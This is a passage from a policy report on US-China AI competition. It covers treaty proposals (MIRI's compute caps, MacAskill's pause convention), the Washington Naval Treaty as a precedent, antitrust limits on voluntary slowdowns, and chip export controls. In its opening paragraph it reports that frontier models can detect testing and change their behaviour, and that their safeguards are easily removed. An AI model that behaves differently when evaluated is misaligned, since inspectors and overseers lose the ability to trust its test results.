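A limit on **capabilities** would target what governments actually fear, and it would not go out of date in the same way. An agreement could forbid models that can design new pathogens, for example. But Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Anyone with a copy of a model can also cheaply remove many of its safeguards after the inspectors leave. Above all, inspectors can test only the models they know about.

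**Uses** are the hardest to check, since the same model can run in a hospital or a missile base. An agreement on uses can still be worthwhile if neither side much wants to break it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that stop people from firing nuclear weapons without permission. The sharing needed no inspection, and the United States did it because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want governments to share research on keeping AI under control for the same reason. That would make an accident less likely, though it would not slow the race.

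### Two treaty proposals

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of superintelligence until it was safe to proceed. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

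The limit on clusters is strict because of breakout time. Sixteen H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. If a government hid a hundred such clusters and managed to link them, it could finish an illegal run of 10^24 operations in under three weeks, but one of 10^26 would still take five years, which is a comfortable margin. But if its researchers kept improving their methods sixfold each year, after two years they could get the same result in about 50 days. The treaty therefore needs its ban on research, which would be the hardest part for inspectors to enforce because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook or in someone's head.

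The treaty would also rely partly on force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. This would turn MAIM's threat of sabotage into a penalty for breaking written rules. The treaty would at least set a numerical red line, but most of the doubts about sabotage would remain if the rogue data centre belonged to a nuclear power.

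MIRI's researchers admitted that the political will for their treaty did not exist. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, proposed a plan that would require much less in advance. A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed a defined threshold marking the start of an explosion in its abilities. The United States would commit beforehand to pause frontier development for one month at that point and to call a convention to draft treaties on the problems ahead.

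A one-month pause would be a small sacrifice for a country that leads by about five months, and neither side would have to give up anything until the danger was visible. But the panel would have to recognise the threshold while labs were under pressure to deny that it had been reached, and the pause would come when each month mattered most. Drafting would also be rushed, although diplomats can work quickly, as they did when they negotiated the Washington Naval Treaty in 12 weeks.

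### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and naming the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The treaty signed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five powers also agreed to stop building new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

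The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary for capital ships. A battleship took three years or more to build, in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could watch, and its cost showed up in the national budget. Rivals could therefore detect cheating and build ships in response before the cheater gained an advantage.

Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. That left Japan the strongest power in its own waters. American code breakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew it would settle for 60% of the American total. A ratio for AI compute would be harder to agree on. China has about a seventh of the American total and would have little reason to agree to stay behind unless it got something comparable in return.

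The treaty's limits shifted the competition to other kinds of ship. It set no limit on the number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, so the navies competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size until another treaty limited them in 1930. Some governments also exceeded the weight limit. In 1936 an explosion forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into Gibraltar, where the British found that it was well over 10,000 tons. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, and aircraft from two of the Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, attacked Pearl Harbor. A cap on training compute would push labs towards whatever the cap left out.

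Japan ended the treaty by openly withdrawing, not by secretly cheating. Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the beginning, and in the 1930s nationalists and the armed forces gained control of policy. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The notice period kept anyone from getting a head start. The United States began the battleship *North Carolina* eight days before Japan began the *Yamato* in 1937, and finished it eight months sooner.

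The Washington Naval Treaty saved its members a great deal of money and kept peace among them at sea while it was in force. But it restrained Japan only as long as Japan's leaders preferred it to an arms race. An AI agreement would have the same weakness and would give much less warning, since a government could start training a new model the same week it gave notice.

### Slowing down without a treaty

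Companies can hold back without an agreement between governments. In 2026 the leaders of several American AI labs publicly supported slowing AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could hold safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

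The legal problem remains even if the lawsuit fails. Antitrust law treats an agreement between rivals to produce less as a harm to their customers, and a joint pause can look like such an agreement. In a survey the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown.

A government limit would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. It would also address the larger weakness of a voluntary slowdown, which would bind only American companies and let Chinese labs catch up unless they joined. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. If companies hold back for that reason, they would give up less under a treaty,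 because it would forbid things they had already decided not to do.

### The two routes under the three tests

Restraint based on fear does badly on the first test. If sabotage only delays a project, a country that bids for dominance and is sabotaged ends up little worse off than if it had given up the bid, unless the sabotage leads to war. Reassurance reduces the motive to attack first but does nothing to stop a rival from racing.

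MAIM is also vulnerable to shocks. A method for training models across many small, hidden sites would remove the threat of sabotage it depends on, and a crisis over Taiwan could lead either government to mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. MAIM has one advantage over a treaty in monitoring, because spying doesn't require the other side's consent. But spies see only part of what is happening, and under MAIM a mistaken report could lead to an attack.

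Restraint by agreement passes the first test only if each side can detect a breach and respond before the breakout is complete. This is achievable now for very large training runs, because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is not achievable now for limits on capabilities or uses, except where neither government gains much from breaking them.

Better algorithms are the shock most likely to break an agreement, because they shorten breakout time even if both sides comply. Regular reviews could lower the limits as methods improved, but both governments would have to agree to each cut, possibly under new leaders. A treaty confined to the largest training runs could therefore last for some years, as the naval treaty did. A permanent ban would require inspectors to police research itself, and nobody has shown how they could do that.

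## When export controls could be relaxed

Any settlement or treaty on AI would probably have to address American chip controls, because Beijing counts them among its main grievances. Washington has loosened some of them since 2025, mostly in return for trade concessions or after company lobbying. It has not said what a control would have to achieve before officials could lift it.

### Where the rules stand

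Nvidia's H200, announced in 2023, is the most advanced chip that the United States has licensed for sale to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, used to refuse nearly all requests to sell such chips there. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has reviewed requests case by case.

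The rule sorts chips partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS will consider exports of chips with a TPP below 21,000 if their memory speed is also below a limit. Nvidia's B200, one generation newer, is over the TPP limit at 36,000. An exporter must also certify that the exports will not delay American customers' orders, and that it will ship China no more than half as many of the chips as it has shipped to American customers.

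Chinese orders have been weak, largely because Beijing has restricted them. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

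Chip sales to China became easier on paper, but Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips remotely. The BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government formally published it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

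Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years for 10^26. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to run a business or do modest research without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials regard as likely smuggling routes.

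China has its own export controls. It has suspended some of its restrictions on selling dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). In October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad, but would not apply to foreigners using them through websites or apps, or to technology that is already public. Beijing could offer to relax these controls in a future bargain, or it could keep adding to them, as Washington has with its own.

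### Why controls ratchet upward

In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Previous governments had used a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead. The first broad chip controls came three weeks after the speech. Officials can use a sliding scale to decide when a chip is old enough to sell, but they can't do that with a goal of the largest possible lead, because any useful sale makes the lead smaller.

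The "small yard" that Biden's officials had promised grew because companies kept finding gaps in its "high fence".

| Date | The gap | The American response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chinese companies could buy the best AI chips | Licences for the fastest chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits | A new performance measure that covered the H800 |
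| December 2024 | Chinese chipmakers could import fast memory | Controls on that memory |
| January 2025 | Chips could reach China through other countries | A worldwide licensing system, and a control on the weights of some closed models |
| September 2025 | Blacklisted companies could buy through subsidiaries | The Affiliates Rule, which covers firms that blacklisted companies own by half or more |
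| November 2026 | Chinese companies could rent chips abroad | Licences for data centres that serve them |

Each round of US export controls followed from the one before. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised a year-old rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and revised the controls again fifteen months later in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its newest rule covers remote access to chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS reasoned that if Chinese companies should not buy a chip, it made little sense to let them rent the same chip in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over the internet was not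 an export.

A fixed threshold also becomes stricter over time, even if no one changes it. Since 2023 the main threshold for data-centre chips has been a TPP of 4,800. That was 30% of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, and is 13% of the B200's. As American chips improve, a Chinese buyer limited to chips below the threshold falls further behind every year.

American officials have also lost confidence in their ability to tell civilian Chinese customers from military ones. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) traces this change from the 1990s, when American policy was to approve dual-use exports for civilian customers and refuse those that would directly strengthen China's army. As China's companies, government and armed forces became more closely linked, officials found that distinction harder to make and moved towards limits on the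 whole country. Kot's evidence is a single case, but recent rules are consistent with this account. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever that company operates.

The last reason is political, since a president who lifts a control can expect critics to call it a gift to Beijing. Tang reports that senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licences for advanced chips and would track where the chips go. In November Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restricting sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Remarks like that make even a technically sensible relaxation look like a favour. Officials also have a reason to keep a control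 they think has become useless, since Beijing may make concessions to have it removed.

Washington has sometimes loosened its export controls. Morrison Foerster describe the expansion since 2022 as coming "in fits and starts". The Trump administration refused to enforce the worldwide licensing system after American companies and allied governments protested, and the November rule repealed most of it. Nvidia lobbied for months before Washington allowed H200 sales. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks as part of an exchange with China over rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Officials did not find in any of these cases that a control had achieved its purpose.

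### How the West relaxed its controls on computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Any member could veto another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc or China. Western computers were years ahead of Soviet ones for most of that period, but the members did not close CoCom until March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Russia became a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body that replaced CoCom.

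CoCom's extra restrictions on China had collapsed much earlier, after Britain, which wanted the trade, stopped applying them in 1957 and most other members followed. Controls shared by several countries can therefore end because one country gives up on them, and they are hard to rebuild. No member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can veto another's exports, so when the United States wanted Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools after 2022, it had to persuade each government separately.

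After 1994, the United States kept restricting sales of fast computers to China and Russia, and it had to keep deciding which speeds to restrict. *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, set out three conditions for a control to make sense. An important military task must require the computer, the countries of concern must have people able to use it for that task, and governments must be able to keep those countries from getting it.

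The last condition depends on how easily the computer can be controlled. A computer is hard to control if it is small and cheap, thousands are already in use, dealers sell it worldwide, and buyers can install and expand it themselves. It is easier to control if it fills a room and needs the maker's engineers to keep it running. The control threshold should therefore be above the best computer a determined buyer could get anyway and below what an important military task requires. If ordinary computers become good enough for every such task, the control is no longer justified.

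Until 1995, Washington treated any computer above 1,500 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops) as a supercomputer. Goodman and his colleagues estimated that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were already beyond control, so the old threshold was about a third of what a determined buyer could get. They expected the figure to reach 7,000 by 1997, which is growth of about 25% a year from the midpoint of their estimate (4,500 × 1.25² ≈ 7,000).

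In October 1995 President Bill Clinton raised the limit to 7,000 Mtops for civilian customers in a group of about 50 countries that included China and Russia. By the study's forecast, ordinary machines would reach that limit in about two years. He set the limit for military customers in the same countries at 2,000, well below the level the study considered uncontrollable. That limit could not deny those armies much, but it kept American companies from supplying them.

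Growing at 25% a year, the performance of uncontrollable machines would have reached about 11,000 Mtops by 1999, and in July of that year Clinton announced a new civilian limit of 12,300. The limit then rose much faster, to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later, because manufacturers were putting more and faster processors into ordinary servers. Even a desktop computer could be fast enough to fall under the export rules, and in 1999 Apple advertised one by showing it surrounded by tanks.

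Relaxing the controls had drawbacks. Congress's auditors complained in 1998 that the Stanford study had offered little evidence that these computers could not be controlled, and that the government had not properly assessed how foreign armies would use them. That year an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress had already reacted to sales of this kind by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 Mtops to these countries.

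### Four grounds for relaxing

CoCom ended because it no longer had a purpose. Clinton raised the computer thresholds because the old ones had little effect on what buyers could get. The Stanford study gives another reason to relax a control, which is that no important military task needs the machine. A government can also lift a control in exchange for a concession.

| Ground | Evidence it would need |
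|---|---|
| The purpose is achieved | A goal stated in advance, and signs that the result would survive without the control |
| The control no longer denies anything | A substitute of similar quality, in large enough numbers, from a supplier outside the control |
| The item no longer matters militarily | A list of military tasks and the computing power each one needs |
| The other side gives verified restraint in return | A specific limit that outsiders can check, worth about as much as the relief |

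#### The purpose

BIS says its newest rule is meant to weaken the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Chinese companies still train advanced models, a few months behind the American ones, so Washington has not achieved this aim.

A growing American lead would not necessarily persuade officials to relax export controls, because they could credit the controls for it and keep them. If the lead shrank, they could ask for stricter ones. To avoid this, Washington would have to set a threshold for relaxing them beforehand, such as a 12-month lead held for two years.

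Any decision to relax controls would also have to account for how much it would shorten the lead. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, doubling China's compute would shorten its lag by roughly ln 2/ln 6 of a year, or a little under five months. A government with an 18-month lead and a declared minimum of 12 months would still be above its minimum, but a five-month lead would almost disappear.

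Export controls could also lose their purpose if China's intentions changed, as Russia's seemed to in 1991. American officials would need several years of evidence to believe that they had.

#### Foreign availability

Huawei's Ascend 910C runs at around four-fifths of the speed of Nvidia's H200 on 16-bit numbers, so Chinese chips are close in quality. But Huawei makes far too few to replace Nvidia's. The case for relaxing controls because China has substitutes is weakest for ASML's chip-printing machines, which have none.

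Chinese companies would apparently buy more H200s if Beijing let them. AsiaOne reports that they face growing demand for computing power while their government restricts H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Beijing's reluctance to import the chips is therefore not proof of foreign availability, which means that a buyer can get something just as good elsewhere.

A narrower relaxation is easier to justify. The January rule still lets officials consider a licence case by case when a foreign-made product outside the controls does the same job. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, has a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400, far below Huawei's best chips. But China is short of chips of every kind, so even a mediocre one adds to its total, and the H20's fast memory makes it quite good at running trained models.

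#### Military importance

Many military uses of AI need few chips. A model that recognises vehicles in drone footage can run on a handful of chips, and China's army can get that many from Huawei or from smugglers. Chip controls cannot deny it such tools, but they can limit very large training runs and the computing power available to run thousands of copies of a strong model at once, for instance to search for weaknesses in another country's networks.

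Any particular task needs fewer chips each year as methods improve, so a control meant to prevent it eventually becomes pointless. But by then China's army will want something better, because American defences will have improved too. This is therefore a good reason to relax controls on old chips, but a weak one for recent chips such as the H200, which is still useful.

Kot's argument also suggests that if Washington restricts the whole country because it cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones, it could relax the controls once it can. China would have to let outsiders see who uses the chips, or loosen the links between its technology companies and its army, which Xi has spent more than a decade tightening.

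#### Restraint in return

The truce over rare earths and the AI understandings of 2026 would not justify selling more chips. The truce does not limit what either country does with AI, and nobody can verify the understandings.

A better match would tie each sale to how the buyer uses the chips. The January rule does this in part by requiring a buyer to screen its customers, describe its physical security and disclose remote users from certain countries. Washington could also require inspections or records of the largest training runs, and supply only the data centres that accept these terms. This would open the data centres that buy new chips to checks, but the rest of China's computing would stay hidden.

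Beijing would probably refuse such conditions for a chip it is already turning away. It would be more interested in newer chips, fast memory or chipmaking tools. These are also the concessions Washington would regret most if the deal collapsed, because a Chinese factory would keep any tools it had received and could go on making chips with them for years.

### The argument over selling chips

Supporters of selling chips to China say the sales keep it dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving to Huawei's takes time and money. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to switch, and Huawei gains revenue and experience that help it improve.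 Sales also help Nvidia pay for its next generation of chips.

Opponents answer that Chinese labs lack computing power most, so each chip helps them directly. Huawei already sells about as many AI chips as it can make, so losing some customers to Nvidia would not slow it much. Beijing intends to replace American chips whatever Washington allows, so it would buy them only until it could do without them.

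Events in 2026 support the opponents' view of Beijing. Chinese officials let some companies have about 10,000 H200s each and held back the rest, as a government might if it wanted some extra computing power without becoming dependent. But the same events weaken the claim that selling the H200 is very dangerous. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 of them would take almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations. The 600,000 in Hong Kong, however, would be enough for twenty clusters of 30,000 chips, each able to do the same work in a little over three months.

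The US government charges a 25% tariff on these chips when they pass through the United States on their way to China. Because it earns money from each sale, it may judge the risks more leniently.

Renting chips to Chinese companies would serve Washington better than selling them, though the arguments on both sides concern selling. An American company that rents out chips can cut a customer off and see roughly how much computing the customer uses. Chinese developers who rent also still write their programs for Nvidia chips. Yet in January Washington relaxed the rules for selling H200s, which cannot be taken back once sold, and in November it tightened the rules for renting. The November rule made sense as a way to stop Chinese companies from using better chips than they are allowed to buy. Washington could still make rental licences its first form of relief.

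### Building an end into the rules

#### Expiry dates

Most American export controls last until somebody removes them. If a control expired after, say, three years unless renewed, officials who wanted to keep it would have to explain what it still achieved, and they could let it end without an announcement that looked like a concession. But a government that wants to keep its controls can usually get around an expiry date. The law behind American export controls expired in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. In 2018 Congress passed a new law with no expiry date.

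#### Thresholds that move

The export threshold could rise with the best available chip, as it did under the sliding scale. Suppose China could buy any chip with up to 40% of the TPP of the best chip sold in the US. The limit would have been about 6,300 when the H100 was the best. With the B200 it would be 14,400, slightly too low to allow the H200, but the next generation of chips would raise it enough. No president would have to defend the change, because the limit would rise automatically.

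The 1990s show that such a formula should follow the chips actually on sale, since a fixed growth rate would have failed badly after 1999. They also show that it needs a limit on total numbers, because a buyer can link many weaker chips together. The January rule sets this limit at half the American total, and the November rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres.

#### Staged relief

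Libya is a precedent for easing trade restrictions in stages. It gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, and American and British teams removed key equipment the next month. Washington lifted most of its trade restrictions on Libya in April 2004 and took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Each stage followed something outsiders had seen Libya do. But a government might refuse the same deal because NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011.

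Washington could relax AI export controls in stages, starting with the concessions that are easiest to reverse. It would first license remote access to chips, then allow sales of older chips in small batches, then newer chips, and it would consider chipmaking tools last, if at all.

#### Automatic reimposition

Relief can also have an expiry date, so that the control returns unless both governments are satisfied. The trade truce already works this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for only a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) then added two months. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reported that China extended several of its own suspensions for the same period, including its suspension of a ban on selling dual-use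 goods to 16 American companies and organisations. Either government can punish the other by letting its suspension lapse, without making a new decision.

Two months is too short for companies to plan around, and frequent deadlines give each side a regular chance to demand more. A longer period would help, with the control returning early if inspectors found a breach.

Automatically reimposing export controls stops only the chips that have not yet shipped. Suppose Washington released 10,000 chips a month and took four months to discover that China had broken its side of the deal. China would keep 40,000 chips, compared with 600,000 if Washington had released that many at the start.
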